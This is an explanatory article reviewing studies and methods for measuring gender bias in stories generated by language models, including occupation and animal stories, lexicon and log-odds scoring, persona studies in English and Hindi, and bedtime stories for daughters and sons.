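The paper's title refers to its argument that neutrality makes things worse, because models that avoid gender remove female characters while many male ones remain. The results for cats support this argument. People used a neutral pronoun or none for 53% of cats, and called cats "she" more often than any other animal, while the models used a neutral pronoun or none for 89% of cats in the same setting. But the differences between models are evidence against it. OLMo 3 was the most neutral, yet it had the second-highest share of female animals and by far the lowest share of male ones. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral, and the extra animals it gendered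 were male. Training a model only to use fewer neutral pronouns would therefore probably lead to more stories about male animals.

### Children's stories with a trait in the prompt

Masoudian and colleagues collected 148,082 children's stories from five models. Some prompts contained no trait, and others contained one, two or six from a list of 25 personality traits and three kinds of ending. Psychological research associates 12 of the traits, such as assertiveness, with men and 12, such as empathy, with women. The researchers counted male and female words using a list of 14,255 gendered words and names.

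When the prompt included no trait, four of the five models used many more male words than female ones. Adding a single trait or ending narrowed this gap on average in all four. Traits associated with women narrowed it, while traits associated with men widened it. Two traits associated with the same gender had a stronger effect on average than one. For 19 of the 24 traits, most models shifted towards the gender that the psychological research would predict.

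Positive traits associated with men were an exception, reducing men's lead over women in every model but the smallest. Masoudian and colleagues connect this with the "women are wonderful" effect, people's tendency, found in psychology, to judge women more favourably than men. Menz and colleagues' results for arrogant doctors fit the same pattern, since unpleasant words led to men and pleasant ones to women. Audits that add traits to prompts should therefore balance pleasant and unpleasant ones. Otherwise, auditors may mistake an association between women and niceness for one between women and a particular trait.

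The word count includes every character, so a story about a brave girl with a father, two brothers and a wizard could easily count as male. The scores show that male words dominate, but they don't show how often the hero is a boy.

### Why workers are often female and animals male

Three of these studies tested GPT-4o. In Chen and colleagues' stories about workers, the share of men was on average 19 percentage points lower than in the US workforce. In *Neutrality Bites*, the model wrote about 14 male animals for every female one. In Masoudian and colleagues' plain children's stories, roughly 72% of its gendered words were male. The choice of models therefore can't be the only reason the results differ. The stories requested and the ways of measuring them also affect the results.

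Some of the difference in results comes from how the studies measured gender. Chen and colleagues coded one main character per story, while Masoudian and colleagues counted every gendered word, including those for side characters. This can't explain the results for the animal stories, because the researchers coded those by main character.

Human habits explain more. People who finished the animal story used "he" for three out of four of the animals they gendered, and *Neutrality Bites* cites research showing that children's books favour males more strongly among animals than among humans. A model that learned from such books would do the same. The young audience is probably not the reason, since Spillner briefly tried requesting children's stories about the same jobs and got similar results.

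A job title also evokes a well-known stereotype. The doctor and the nurse are the standard example in research on gender bias, so AI companies have had strong reason to address stereotypes about jobs and much less reason to address stereotypes about bears. This would explain why women gained the most in prestigious jobs like medicine and law, while carpenters stayed male.

The male default for characters without a job may extend beyond English. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) reports that all three tested models mostly wrote male protagonists in Urdu stories when the prompt gave no gender.

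A factorial audit could separate these explanations by requesting stories about a child, a doctor, a bear, and a bear who is a doctor, and coding every main character's gender by the same rules. If the bear doctors are female more often than the other bears, the job title affects the character's gender.

### Is post-training responsible?

Several of these researchers suspect that post-training led the models to write workers as women. Spillner suggests that the people who rated ChatGPT's answers overcorrected for the best-known stereotypes. Spillner also admits that the pattern could come from short stories on the internet, and that outsiders can't check this for a closed model.

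Chen and colleagues tried to test the idea by giving their prompt to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that OpenAI released without this kind of post-training. The protagonist was male in 82.0% of its stories, the opposite of GPT-4o's tendency. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on older text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

Gadhia and colleagues' study is a better test because it follows one model through its training. The odds that OLMo 3 would make a worker female were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model had made half of the workers female, the model would have made 76% of them female after the third stage. The stereotypes remained, with secretaries and nurses still the most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics the least.

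Part of the jump from the base model to the first stage may come from a difference in prompt wording. The base model can't follow instructions, so it received a first-person description with the start of a narrative to continue. The later stages all used the same prompt, but the increases between them are smaller and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

The base model also made more workers female than workforce statistics would predict in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers considered. Post-training can't have caused that. The finding also weakens the comparison with GPT-2 XL, since it shows that a modern model can lean towards women before any post-training. One possible reason is that recent training text includes stories written by earlier chatbots.

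It is also unclear how post-training would have this effect. In the first stage of post-training, OLMo 3 learned to imitate examples in which female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 jobs were about men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither count explains the shift. They also cite *How far can bias go?* (2024), which traced links between gender and jobs from the training text of an older OLMo model into its answers. The base model exaggerated those links, and post-training only partly reduced them.

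Post-training probably strengthened OLMo 3's existing lean towards female workers. The same may be true of ChatGPT, but there is no comparable evidence.

The evidence is weaker for neutral animals. *Neutrality Bites* suggests that companies may have trained their models to avoid gender when it is unclear. The study used animals partly because companies seemed likely to have overlooked them, so the training would have to have taught a general habit that carries over to bears. Ordinary English may explain much of the neutrality, since people also avoided "he" and "she" in 46.7% of their stories. If companies did train for neutrality, OpenAI seems to have relaxed that training, because GPT-5.1 was much less neutral than the older GPT-4o. A researcher could look for the effect of training by giving the animal prompt to OLMo 3's base model and each later version, to see at which stage "he" turns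 into "it".

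## Coding adjectives and other descriptions of characters

When a prompt specifies a girl or a boy as the main character, that character's pronouns mostly match the prompt, so a stereotype is more likely to appear in the descriptions. To find it, a researcher must decide which words describe a character and which character they describe.

Take the sentence "Mara wasn't brave like her strong brother, but she climbed the tower and lit the lamp." There are four main ways to turn sentences like this into data:

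| Method | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting words from a lexicon | The stories and a fixed word list | Uses per thousand words | Counts "brave" and "strong" as if both described Mara |
| Attaching words to characters | The stories, a grammatical parser and coreference resolution | Adjectives and verbs for each character | Lists Mara as "brave" because it ignores the "n't" |
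| Finding over-used words | All the stories in two arms | A ranking of the words that best distinguish the arms | Puts names and very rare words at the top |
| Rating | The stories and a question, such as "How brave is Mara?" | A score for each character | Reflects the rater's own stereotypes |

### Counting words from a lexicon

A lexicon count is quick, and anyone with the same list can repeat it, but it ignores grammar and meaning. The sentence about Mara adds two agency words to her story's total, although one is negated and the other describes her brother. A list that includes "kind" as a character trait also counts the word in "What kind of dragon are you?"

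These errors matter most when they are more common in one arm. Suppose many stories for daughters end with a heroine who "was no longer afraid". Counting fear words would make these heroines look timid, even though the stories are about overcoming fear.

A rule for negation can catch some of these cases. *GenderCARE*, a guide to a gender-bias test from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, describes a separate rule for biased terms that follow words like "not", "no", "never" or "less". A rule that checks only the word just before the term would still miss "far from brave" and "nobody called her brave".

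Lucy and Bamman also point out that common words dominate the total and that related words missing from the list don't count at all. They instead used word embeddings, which represent each word as a series of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. They could then score any adjective or verb by its average similarity to the words on a list, such as 201 words for beauty and sexual attractiveness or 98 for intellect.

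This doesn't work well for power, because "strong" and "weak" appear in similar contexts and therefore have similar embeddings. For power, Lucy and Bamman took the average embedding of 113 words for strength and dominance, subtracted the average of 141 words for weakness, submission and fear, and measured how far each word x points in the resulting direction:

power(x) = cos(x, average of strong words − average of weak words)

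Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024) tested both ways of scoring in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, using words that people had rated for how positive, active and powerful they sound. They hid some of the ratings and tried to predict them from the other words. Subtracting opposites gave rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the human ratings, compared with 0.34 to 0.53 for plain similarity. The test covers single words, so it is only weak evidence of how accurate the score for a whole story is.

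### Attaching words to a character

A parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In the example, it can link "strong" to the brother and "climbed" to "she", and coreference resolution then links "she" to Mara. Lucy and Bamman collected the adjectives that modify each main character's name or pronouns, and the verbs whose subject is that character. This largely avoids counting words that describe somebody else, as long as the coreference is right.

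A program that collects only the adjectives attached to a character's name or pronoun will miss other kinds of description. In "her golden hair", "golden" modifies "hair", so the program won't count it as a description of the girl. Since writers often describe looks this way, the program could seriously underestimate how much description of a heroine's appearance a story contains. It would also miss the noun "coward" in "she was a coward". Verbs can be missed too. In "she climbed the tower and lit the lamp", many parsers mark "she" as the subject of "climbed" only, so the program won't record that she lit the lamp unless the researcher adds a rule for joined verbs.

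Negation needs its own rule here too, but the parser makes this easier by showing which word "not" modifies. The researcher can then record "not brave" as a separate description instead of counting it as "brave".

### Finding over-used words without a list

A lexicon can only find the stereotypes that its makers thought of. The alternative is to compare every word in the two arms and see which ones differ most. Suppose each arm has 10,000 words, and "kind" occurs 40 times in the daughter stories and 20 times in the son stories. The log-odds ratio is

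ln[(40 / 9,960) / (20 / 9,980)] ≈ 0.70

This means that the odds of "kind" are about twice as high in the daughter stories.

If "dainty" occurs three times in the daughter stories and never in the son stories, calculating the ratio requires dividing by zero. Adding a small number to each count avoids this, but the result depends heavily on that number. Adding 0.5 gives a log-odds ratio of about 1.9, while adding 0.01 gives about 5.7. Either way, "dainty" ranks far above "kind", even though it occurs only three times. The online guide *Weighted log odds ratio* notes that obscure words tend to top such rankings however one treats the zeros. A common response is to ignore words that occur fewer than, say, ten times.

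Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, offer a better solution, which they developed to compare political speeches in the US Senate. It adds a prior, which works like a small amount of extra text with ordinary word frequencies, to both arms. If a word occurs y₁ times among n₁ words in one arm and y₂ times among n₂ words in the other, the new log-odds ratio is

δ = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

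where α₀ is the length of the extra text and α is the number of times the word occurs in it. The standard error is roughly √(1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)), and dividing δ by it gives a z-score. Words with a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 are significant at the 5% level, before any correction for testing many words.

If the extra text in the invented example has 1,000 words and the same word frequencies as the two arms combined, it contains "kind" 3 times and "dainty" 0.15 times.

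| Word | Daughter stories | Son stories | Log-odds, no prior | Log-odds with prior | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 40 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| dainty | 3 | 0 | infinite | 3.04 | 2.64 | 1.2 |

"Dainty" still has the larger ratio, but its standard error is so large that the ratio could easily be due to chance. Ranking by z-score puts "kind" first. *Tidy Log Odds* (Silge and Schnoebelen, 2022) describes a software package that does this calculation.

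The choice of prior affects which words stand out. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier version of the method, which used only the generated text as its prior, tended to flag words like "the" and "be". They added ordinary English to the prior and adjusted the settings to keep such words out.

As in the earlier "brave" example, it's safer to count the stories that contain a word than the times it appears, since a single story about a Kind Dragon could repeat "kind" often enough to account for the whole difference.

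### Removing names and gendered words

Before comparing the arms, the researcher has to remove names and words that only express gender. Otherwise "she", "he", "Elara" and "Elias" will top the ranking, even if the model describes girls and boys identically. They also inflate any single-number measure of the difference between the arms.

Deleting words can cause new errors. Grace, Hope and Joy are girls' names as well as ordinary words, so a count that includes the names may overstate how often girls are described as having virtues. But a program that deletes every "hope" would also remove the ordinary word. It's safer to replace every character's name with the same placeholder, using the list of characters made when coding names.

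Gendered nouns need similar care. Coders can replace both "princess" and "prince" with "royal child", because the two words differ only in gender. But if stories for daughters feature princesses and stories for sons feature knights, deleting "princess" would hide a difference in roles.

*Gender Stereotypes in ChatGPT*, a student project from 2023, compared the adjectives in stories without removing gendered words. The project collected 1,200 stories in separate conversations with the prompt "write a story about a CEO with X pronouns", 400 each for she/her, he/him and they/them. It then listed the 50 most frequent adjectives for each group and picked out those that weren't in the other groups' top 50.

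The list for women contained "female", "demanding", "major" and "huge". The list for men contained "happy", "important", "focused", "tough" and "herr". The student had changed "her" to "herr" for characters other than the CEO, to keep them separate from the CEO, and the software mislabeled "herr" as an adjective. "Female" probably just repeats the gender cue, though the men's list had no "male".

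Twenty-four words were in the top 50 only for non-binary CEOs, including "lgbtq", "inclusive", "authentic" and "unsure". Many of these CEOs' stories seem to have been more about being non-binary than about running a company. The prompt may have encouraged this, since few people mention a character's pronouns unless they matter to the story. The comparison is also rough, because a word ranked 50th in one group and 51st in another counts as exclusive to the first. A log-odds ratio would have shown that the two groups hardly differ in how often they use such a word.

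### Ratings by people or by another model

A human reader can see that Mara is brave even though the sentence denies it. In a rating study, people read the stories and answer a fixed question, such as how brave the main character is on a scale from 1 to 7. Readers easily handle negation, context and descriptions of other characters. But they're slow and expensive, they disagree with each other, and they may judge the same act differently in a girl and a boy. Researchers can reduce this last problem by replacing names and pronouns with neutral ones before anyone reads the stories.

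Many audits therefore use people only to check a cheaper method, as Muthukumarana and colleagues did with their lexicon scores.

Another option is to have a model do the rating. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) used a program that infers what a story implies about its protagonist, including traits the story never names. Such a program might infer from "she climbed the tower" that the character is determined. The researchers applied it to stories by GPT-2 and trained a second model to guess the protagonist's gender from the inferences alone. The second model was right 68.15% of the time, so the inferences contained information about gender.

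That information could come from the stories or from the program that made the inferences. If the story uses "she", the program may infer "caring" where it would have inferred "helpful" for "he". Hiding the character's gender from the rater is therefore just as important with a model as with a person. A researcher can also test for this problem by swapping only the pronouns in a finished story and checking whether the ratings change.

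### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 compared with human writers

The first large studies of character descriptions tested models that are now obsolete. Lucy and Bamman took 2,154 characters from 402 novels and other works of fiction, chose ten sentences about each, and had GPT-3 continue every sentence five times. They scored the adjectives and verbs used to describe each character for appearance, intellect and power.

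GPT-3 described female characters more by their appearance and gave male characters more power. Both differences persisted in pairs of stories with the same opening sentence. In the full set, GPT-3 also associated female characters more with intellect, but that difference did not persist in the pairs. Excerpts from the original books showed similar gender gaps.

Lucy and Bamman also checked whether the opening sentence could change this. When the prompt used a thinking verb for the character, such as "interpret" or "critique", GPT-3 went on to describe the character as more intellectual. Verbs that suggest power had no comparable effect. Even after such a verb, characters who weren't male had less power on average than male characters in general.

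Huang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 directly with people. They used 97,219 story ideas from a Reddit forum where users write fiction for each other, and collected 206,226 stories from GPT-3.5 to set against 272,600 by forum members. A program inferred the protagonist's traits from each story. In the table, zero is the average of all the stories, and one unit is one standard deviation:

| | Men, human writers | Women, human writers | Men, GPT-3.5 | Women, GPT-3.5 |
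|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.43 | −0.38 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Active | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.24 | −0.37 |
| In control | −0.47 | −0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Powerful | −0.38 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Appearance | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| Intellect | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.16 |

The gap between women and men was in the same direction for GPT-3.5 as for people on all six measures. The gaps in the table are all somewhat larger for GPT-3.5 (for power, 0.15 compared with 0.07 for people), although Huang and colleagues describe the biases as similar.

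These gender gaps are all small, and much smaller than the difference between human and machine stories. GPT-3.5 wrote more about women's looks than about men's, but less about women's looks than the forum members wrote about men's. Its stories described women's appearance less than the forum's stories did, but the gap between women and men was wider.

The study also didn't assign the protagonists' gender. GPT-3.5 mostly followed the gender in the story idea. People may propose different adventures for heroines than for heroes, so some of the gap may come from the ideas themselves.

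### Present but described differently

A model can write about a group often and still describe it differently from other groups. If 90 of 100 fictional doctors are women, a count of pronouns shows that women are well represented, but not whether the stories call the women "compassionate" and the men "renowned".

Mickel and colleagues studied both questions together. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for short biographies and personas (character profiles), rather than stories, about people in 63 occupations. Some prompts didn't specify gender, as in "Generate a persona of a doctor", while others added "who is a woman", "who is a man" or "who is a non-binary person".

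With the open prompts, the models wrote about women more often than men on average, and more often than expected from the US workforce. To compare descriptions, the researchers generated texts until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men for each prompt and occupation, which took about 1,000 texts on average. They excluded cases where either gender made up less than 10%, and did not analyse non-binary characters because there were too few.

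They then used log-odds ratios to find the words that distinguish women from men within each occupation. Otherwise, if the women were mostly doctors and the men mostly engineers, "doctor" itself would appear to be a word that distinguishes women.

The next step was to check whether these differences resemble those that appear when the prompt states the gender. For engineers, GPT-4o-mini's distinctive words included the following:

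| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | empowered, young | startup, technical |
| Prompt with gender | awards, stanford, underserved | opensource, tackling, venture |

For each word in the first row, the researchers used embeddings to find the closest word in each cell of the second row, then averaged the distances. Their score is the average distance to the words for requested women minus the average distance to the words for requested men. A negative score means the descriptions are closer to those of requested women.

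The score was negative for women and positive for men in every occupation and model that could be compared, so the models described women and men differently rather than only changing the pronoun. The average gap and the share of women were both larger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5. Counting pronouns alone would have shown the increase in women but not the wider gap.

Some of the similarity may be trivial. Mickel and colleagues removed pronouns but apparently not words like "woman" and "female", which still formed their own group among the distinctive words. A text about "a doctor who is a woman" is likely to repeat "woman", which would make the women's descriptions more similar even without any stereotype.

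Mickel and colleagues sorted the distinctive words into 1,500 groups by meaning. Among the groups that appeared in at least three occupations for every model, those with "empathy", "yoga", "passion", "inspire" and "advocate" were associated mainly with women, and one with "sports" and "basketball" was associated mainly with men. In an earlier version of the paper, they also read words in context, for instance to confirm that "tie" usually meant the piece of clothing. In that version, words about appearance were more typical of women but, contrary to the usual stereotype, words about family were more typical of men.

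They also report that 89.7% of the 1,500 groups were at least 50% more common for one gender. This figure is less striking than it seems, because the groups contained only words that the researchers had already selected because they differed between women and men.

Mickel and colleagues argue that writing about more women may spread stereotypes further if the descriptions stay the same. This is plausible for words like "yoga" but harder to judge for "awards" and "prestigious", which were also more typical of women. The researchers consider these two words harmful because they present success as a matter of individual effort. Other readers might see them as a correction of older stereotypes, and word counts can't show which view is right.

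Wölfle and Schmuck (2026) examined two broader dimensions, warmth and competence, in AI-generated ratings, stories and images. These dimensions roughly correspond to communion and agency. Lee reports in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?* that they found stronger gender stereotypes in ChatGPT's output than in content made by people. This fits the slightly larger gaps in Huang and colleagues' data. But the finding covers all three kinds of output together, and a strong stereotype in images wouldn't show that the stories are equally affected.

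### Gender and personality in English and Hindi

Descriptions also depend on what else the prompt says about a character. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) combined gender with personality in the prompts for 23,400 texts from six models. Each prompt told the model to write as a man or woman in India with one of 50 jobs and to produce a work document, such as a teacher's lesson plan or a police officer's incident report. Half the jobs were typically male and half typically female.

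The prompts included 18 personality descriptions, a high and a low version of each of nine traits. Six traits came from HEXACO, a general model of personality that includes agreeableness and conscientiousness. The other three, called the Dark Triad, are Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy. Some prompts left out the personality, and some of those also left out the gender.

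To score texts such as lesson plans, the researchers listed about 200 stereotypically male words (like "decisive") and about as many stereotypically female ones (like "empathetic"). They put the words into short sentences and computed an average embedding for each list. A sentence's score is its similarity to the male average minus its similarity to the female average, and each text gets the score of its most extreme sentence.

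Texts by male characters had more male-typed language than texts by characters of unstated gender, and texts by female characters had less. Machiavellianism and psychopathy moved the language in the male direction, but so did agreeableness, honesty and conscientiousness, by similar amounts. Openness and emotionality moved it in the female direction. Several of these traits had a larger effect than stating the character's gender.

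The detailed results are more mixed than the paper's abstract, which emphasises that the Dark Triad traits go with more stereotyped texts than the socially desirable traits do. If a manipulative personality and an agreeable one both lead to male-typed language, part of the effect may come from having any personality description in the prompt. A shift towards male-typed language also makes a text about a man more stereotyped but a text about a woman less so.

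For five of the six models, Hindi texts without a personality description leaned further towards male-typed language than English ones. Adding a personality changed the Hindi texts less than the English ones. Hindi marks gender on many verbs and adjectives, so its grammar may affect the score. The researchers also translated their word lists from English.

Three people checked the method by reading 50 pairs of texts in each language. The texts in each pair had the same job and gender, but only one came from a prompt that specified a personality. By majority vote, the readers found that text more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. The readers agreed with each other fairly well. This supports the finding that specifying a personality affects stereotyping, but the score could still be wrong about many individual texts.

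### Plot and action

Coding adjectives, even perfectly, would miss stereotypes in what characters do. In *Reflections of ChatGPT on Gender Discourse*, Sarıkaya and Yılmaz first asked ChatGPT directly how men and women divide tasks, and got neutral answers. They then requested ten stories of 150 words each and read them closely. In a story about a family's Sunday, the mother makes the children's breakfast and later prepares the vegetables, while the father flips pancakes and runs the barbecue. The story describes the whole family as happy, so an adjective count would find no difference between the parents.

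Ten stories are too few to show how often ChatGPT divides the housework this way, but they show what to look for in a larger sample. A parser could help by listing who cooks, carries, cleans or repairs things.

Coding verbs is not always enough. Kumar and colleagues describe two texts by a domestic worker with a psychopathic personality, who is a woman in one and a man in the other. The woman secretly sells her employers' cooking oil and plans to put extra spice in their food to give them a stomach ache. The man orders biryani at his employers' expense and wants to show them who's boss. Both break the rules, and a lexicon of hostile words might score them the same, even though only the woman hides her hostility.

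Stories can also differ in how far ahead their characters look. Daily Maverick's *The hidden bias in AI narratives* (2026) discusses ChatGPT stories in which a woman's ends with the warmth of home, while a man called Jacobus lies in bed and imagines being an engineer in five years and running his own company in ten. The article concludes that ChatGPT gives the woman psychological depth and the man a future. A lexicon-based analysis might even find more words about thoughts and feelings in the woman's story and count this as an advantage.

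Researchers can measure such differences across many stories with a short list of factual questions, such as who solves the main problem, whether anyone rescues the protagonist, where the story ends, and whether the protagonist makes plans for later. Two people, or a person and a model, can answer the questions separately for the same stories with names and pronouns hidden. These questions leave less room for a rater's stereotypes than "How brave is Mara?" because raters can find the answers in the text.

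## Bedtime stories for daughters and for sons

In three large studies, researchers asked language models for bedtime stories for daughters and for sons. Muthukumarana et al. tested the most models and counted lexicon words throughout each story. Rooein et al. and Ouyang et al. mostly extracted descriptions of the main character.

| | Muthukumarana and colleagues | Rooein and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
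|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 67,200 planned, 62,873 kept | 5,531 | 349,920 |
| Models | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Languages | English | English | Eight |
| Values of the gender cue | Daughter, son | Daughter, son, child | Girl, boy, child |

### One template, 6,720 contexts

Five of the 12 storytellers in Muthukumarana and colleagues' template are women, such as a mother or a nanny, and four are men. The prompt doesn't specify the gender of the other three, a teacher, a family doctor and a cousin. Combining the 12 storytellers with 35 countries and 16 models gives 6,720 contexts.

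The researchers describe the template in two ways. According to the main text, the storyteller addresses a daughter or son and requests one main character and a clear moral lesson. The appendix template instead has "my [CHILD-GENDER] child" and mentions neither the main character nor the moral. If the models received "my female child", the comparison would still be fair, but the gap might be different for "my daughter".

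After filtering, 353 contexts had no stories left in at least one arm. The main comparison therefore uses 62,711 stories from 6,367 contexts.

### Calculating relative stereotype alignment

The agency and communion words come from *The big two dictionaries* (Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2019). The words for ability, assertiveness, sociability and morality come from dictionaries by Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021), which covered over 80% of the stereotypes that people volunteered about prominent American social groups. The counting program skipped words negated by a nearby "not" or similar term.

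For each category, Muthukumarana and colleagues took the logarithm of the rate ratio:

G = ln(rate in son stories / rate in daughter stories)

For agency, G is ln(34.88 / 32.14) ≈ 0.082.

Missing stories could distort this figure, for example if a model with an unusually bold vocabulary lost more daughter stories than son stories to the filter. The researchers therefore also fitted a model that compares the arms within each context:

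log E[C] = log L + α + θx

Here E[C] is the expected number of matching words, L is the total length of the stories, α is the baseline for the context, and x is −1 for daughters and +1 for sons. Going from daughter to son raises x by 2, so the adjusted G is 2θ. For agency, this is again 0.082, so the missing stories hardly affected the result.

The rates below are per thousand words, and the last column uses the adjusted estimates:

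| Category | Daughters | Sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

In a 150-word story, these rates mean about 0.4 more agency words and 0.5 fewer communion words for a son than for a daughter. A parent couldn't notice a difference this small in one story and might not notice it after reading fifty.

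Relative stereotype alignment combines two categories into one number by subtracting one G from the other:

G(agency) − G(communion) = 0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151

The ratio of agency words to communion words is 16.3% higher in stories for sons than in stories for daughters (e^0.151 ≈ 1.163). Stories for daughters contain about 65 agency words for every 100 communion words, and stories for sons contain about 76.

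A positive alignment doesn't necessarily mean that agency words became more common, because a drop in communion words has the same effect. Similarly, the alignment of high against low morality is negative (−0.157) even though words for high morality were 1.7% more common in stories for sons, because words for low morality were 19.0% more common. A simple explanation may be that stories for sons have more villains.

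### Differences between models

Of the 16 models, all but Llama 3.2 1B produced enough usable stories for a separate estimate. All 15 estimates showed a positive alignment of agency against communion, and 14 were still significant after Holm's correction. They range from 0.025 for Mistral 7B, which could be due to chance, to 0.402 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Sonnet's stories, the ratio of agency to communion words was about 49% higher for sons than for daughters.

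Models with similar alignments can differ in which kind of word varies between stories for sons and daughters. GPT-4.1, with an alignment of 0.075, used agency words at almost the same rate for both (0.9% higher for sons) but used 6.4% fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B, with an alignment of 0.094, used 10.1% more agency words for sons and communion words at almost the same rate for both.

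Across GPT-4.1's five sets of stories, agency words ranged from about 2% less common in stories for sons than in those for daughters to about 3% more common, while communion words were 4% to 9% less common for sons in every set. The alignment was positive in all five sets, at roughly 0.11, 0.02, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10. It was also positive in every set for the other 14 models. One set would therefore have been enough to find the direction for any model, but not to estimate the size reliably, since GPT-4.1's largest value is about five times its smallest.

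The model affects the vocabulary much more than the child's gender does. In stories for daughters, GPT-OSS 20B used 16.88 agency words per thousand and Gemma 3 12B used 45.55. Gemma's stories for daughters also used far more agency words than GPT-OSS's stories for sons.

### Storytellers and countries

When all models' results were combined, agency words were more common in stories for sons and communion words were more common in stories for daughters, for every storyteller and every country. The agency gap ranged from 0.4% for families from the Philippines to 16% for families from Iran. Some of the 35 gaps would be larger than others by chance alone, and Muthukumarana and colleagues caution that they haven't shown a significant difference between every pair of countries. Individual models reversed the pattern for some countries.

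The storyteller's gender made little difference to the agency and communion gaps. Agency words were 7.5% more common for sons than for daughters when a woman told the story and 9.6% more common when a man did, a difference that chance could explain. The storyteller's gender had its clearest effect on the sociability gap. Words for high sociability were 11% less common for sons than for daughters with a female storyteller and 18% less common with a male storyteller.

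### Why the career result is weak

Career words were more than twice as common in stories for sons as in stories for daughters, by far the largest relative difference in the audit. The 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 174% more common in stories for sons. But this result is based on only 320 matches in 62,711 stories, about 100 in stories for daughters and 220 in stories for sons. Three models, including GPT-4.1, never used a career word.

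The lexicon explains why there are so few. It comes from a well-known test of word associations, and *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) lists its eight career words: executive, management, professional, corporation, salary, office, business and career. These words are more typical of business writing than of bedtime stories. A story about a girl who becomes an astronaut could easily contain none of them, while the phrase "minds his own business" would count as a match even though it has nothing to do with careers.

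The difference is statistically significant, so these eight words are probably more common in these models' stories for sons. But it shows very little about the jobs in the stories. To study the jobs, a researcher would need to count words like "baker", "sailor" and "doctor", or ask directly what work each character does.

### Comparing the word counts with human judgement

Muthukumarana and colleagues had three people compare 50 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story for a daughter and one for a son, with the same model, storyteller and country. The readers were aged 18 to 25, had engineering backgrounds, and spoke Sinhala as their first language and English fluently. They scored each pair on five qualities, from −2 (much more of the quality in story A) to +2 (much more in story B). Their instructions were to consider what the characters do and to ignore individual keywords.

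The readers agreed well with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.76 and 0.80 for agency, communion, ability and family. The researchers then checked whether the pairs with the largest differences in word counts were also the ones with the largest differences according to the readers. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both methods put the pairs in exactly the same order:

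| Quality | Correlation between word counts and readers |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 |
| Agency | 0.25 |
| Family | 0.12 |
| Ability | 0.04 |

Only the correlation for communion is clearly above zero. The career lexicon had just two matches in the 100 stories, too few for a meaningful correlation.

The readers agreed about as well on ability as on the other qualities, so disagreement between them can't explain the low figures. A more likely reason is that characters show ability through what they do. A girl who works out how to get a goat across a river is capable, even if the story never calls her "clever". Kindness may be easier to count because bedtime stories tend to name it. Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues found that their dictionaries matched people's ratings, but the results for agency show that a lexicon must be checked again for each kind of text.

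Short stories are also hard to score with a lexicon. A typical story contains about five agency words, so one wrong match changes its rate by about a fifth. Across 60,000 stories such errors could cancel out, and the average gap might still reflect a real difference in how bold the characters are. They wouldn't cancel out if the lexicon made different errors in stories for daughters and stories for sons, for example by missing more of the characters' brave acts in stories for daughters. Fifty pairs are too few to rule this out.

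The same readers' average scores could have helped to show more directly whether they found more agency in the stories for sons. Muthukumarana and colleagues report how well the readers' scores match the word counts, but not the averages. Until someone publishes average scores for a larger sample, the 8.5% figure is best read as a difference in vocabulary, which is also how the researchers interpret it.

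Replacing the readers with a language model didn't solve the problem. A model that the researchers call GPT Astra-6 scored the same 50 pairs, and its agreement with the readers was between 0.18 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A program that classifies whole sentences may work better than a word list. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) compared ways of telling agentic from communal language, and matching words from a list scored no higher than 46.65 out of 100 on any measure. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of student writing, uses a classifier that correctly labeled 91.69% of test sentences as agentic or communal. But the classifier learned from sentences in biographies, where agency often means winning an award. Researchers would need to check it against human readers before using it on bedtime stories.

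### Looking for the child's gender inside a model

The matched prompts show that changing the gender cue changes the stories, but not how this happens inside the model. Muthukumarana and colleagues investigated this in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. It turns each word or part of a word in the prompt into a long list of numbers, then updates the lists in 28 steps called layers.

The researchers first trained a simple program, called a probe, to identify the child's gender from the numbers the language model produces at layers 7, 14 and 21. The probe was right at least 99.75% of the time, even for countries that weren't in its training data. This is unsurprising because the prompt states the child's gender. Using these numbers as well didn't reliably improve predictions of how much the word rates would differ in each context.

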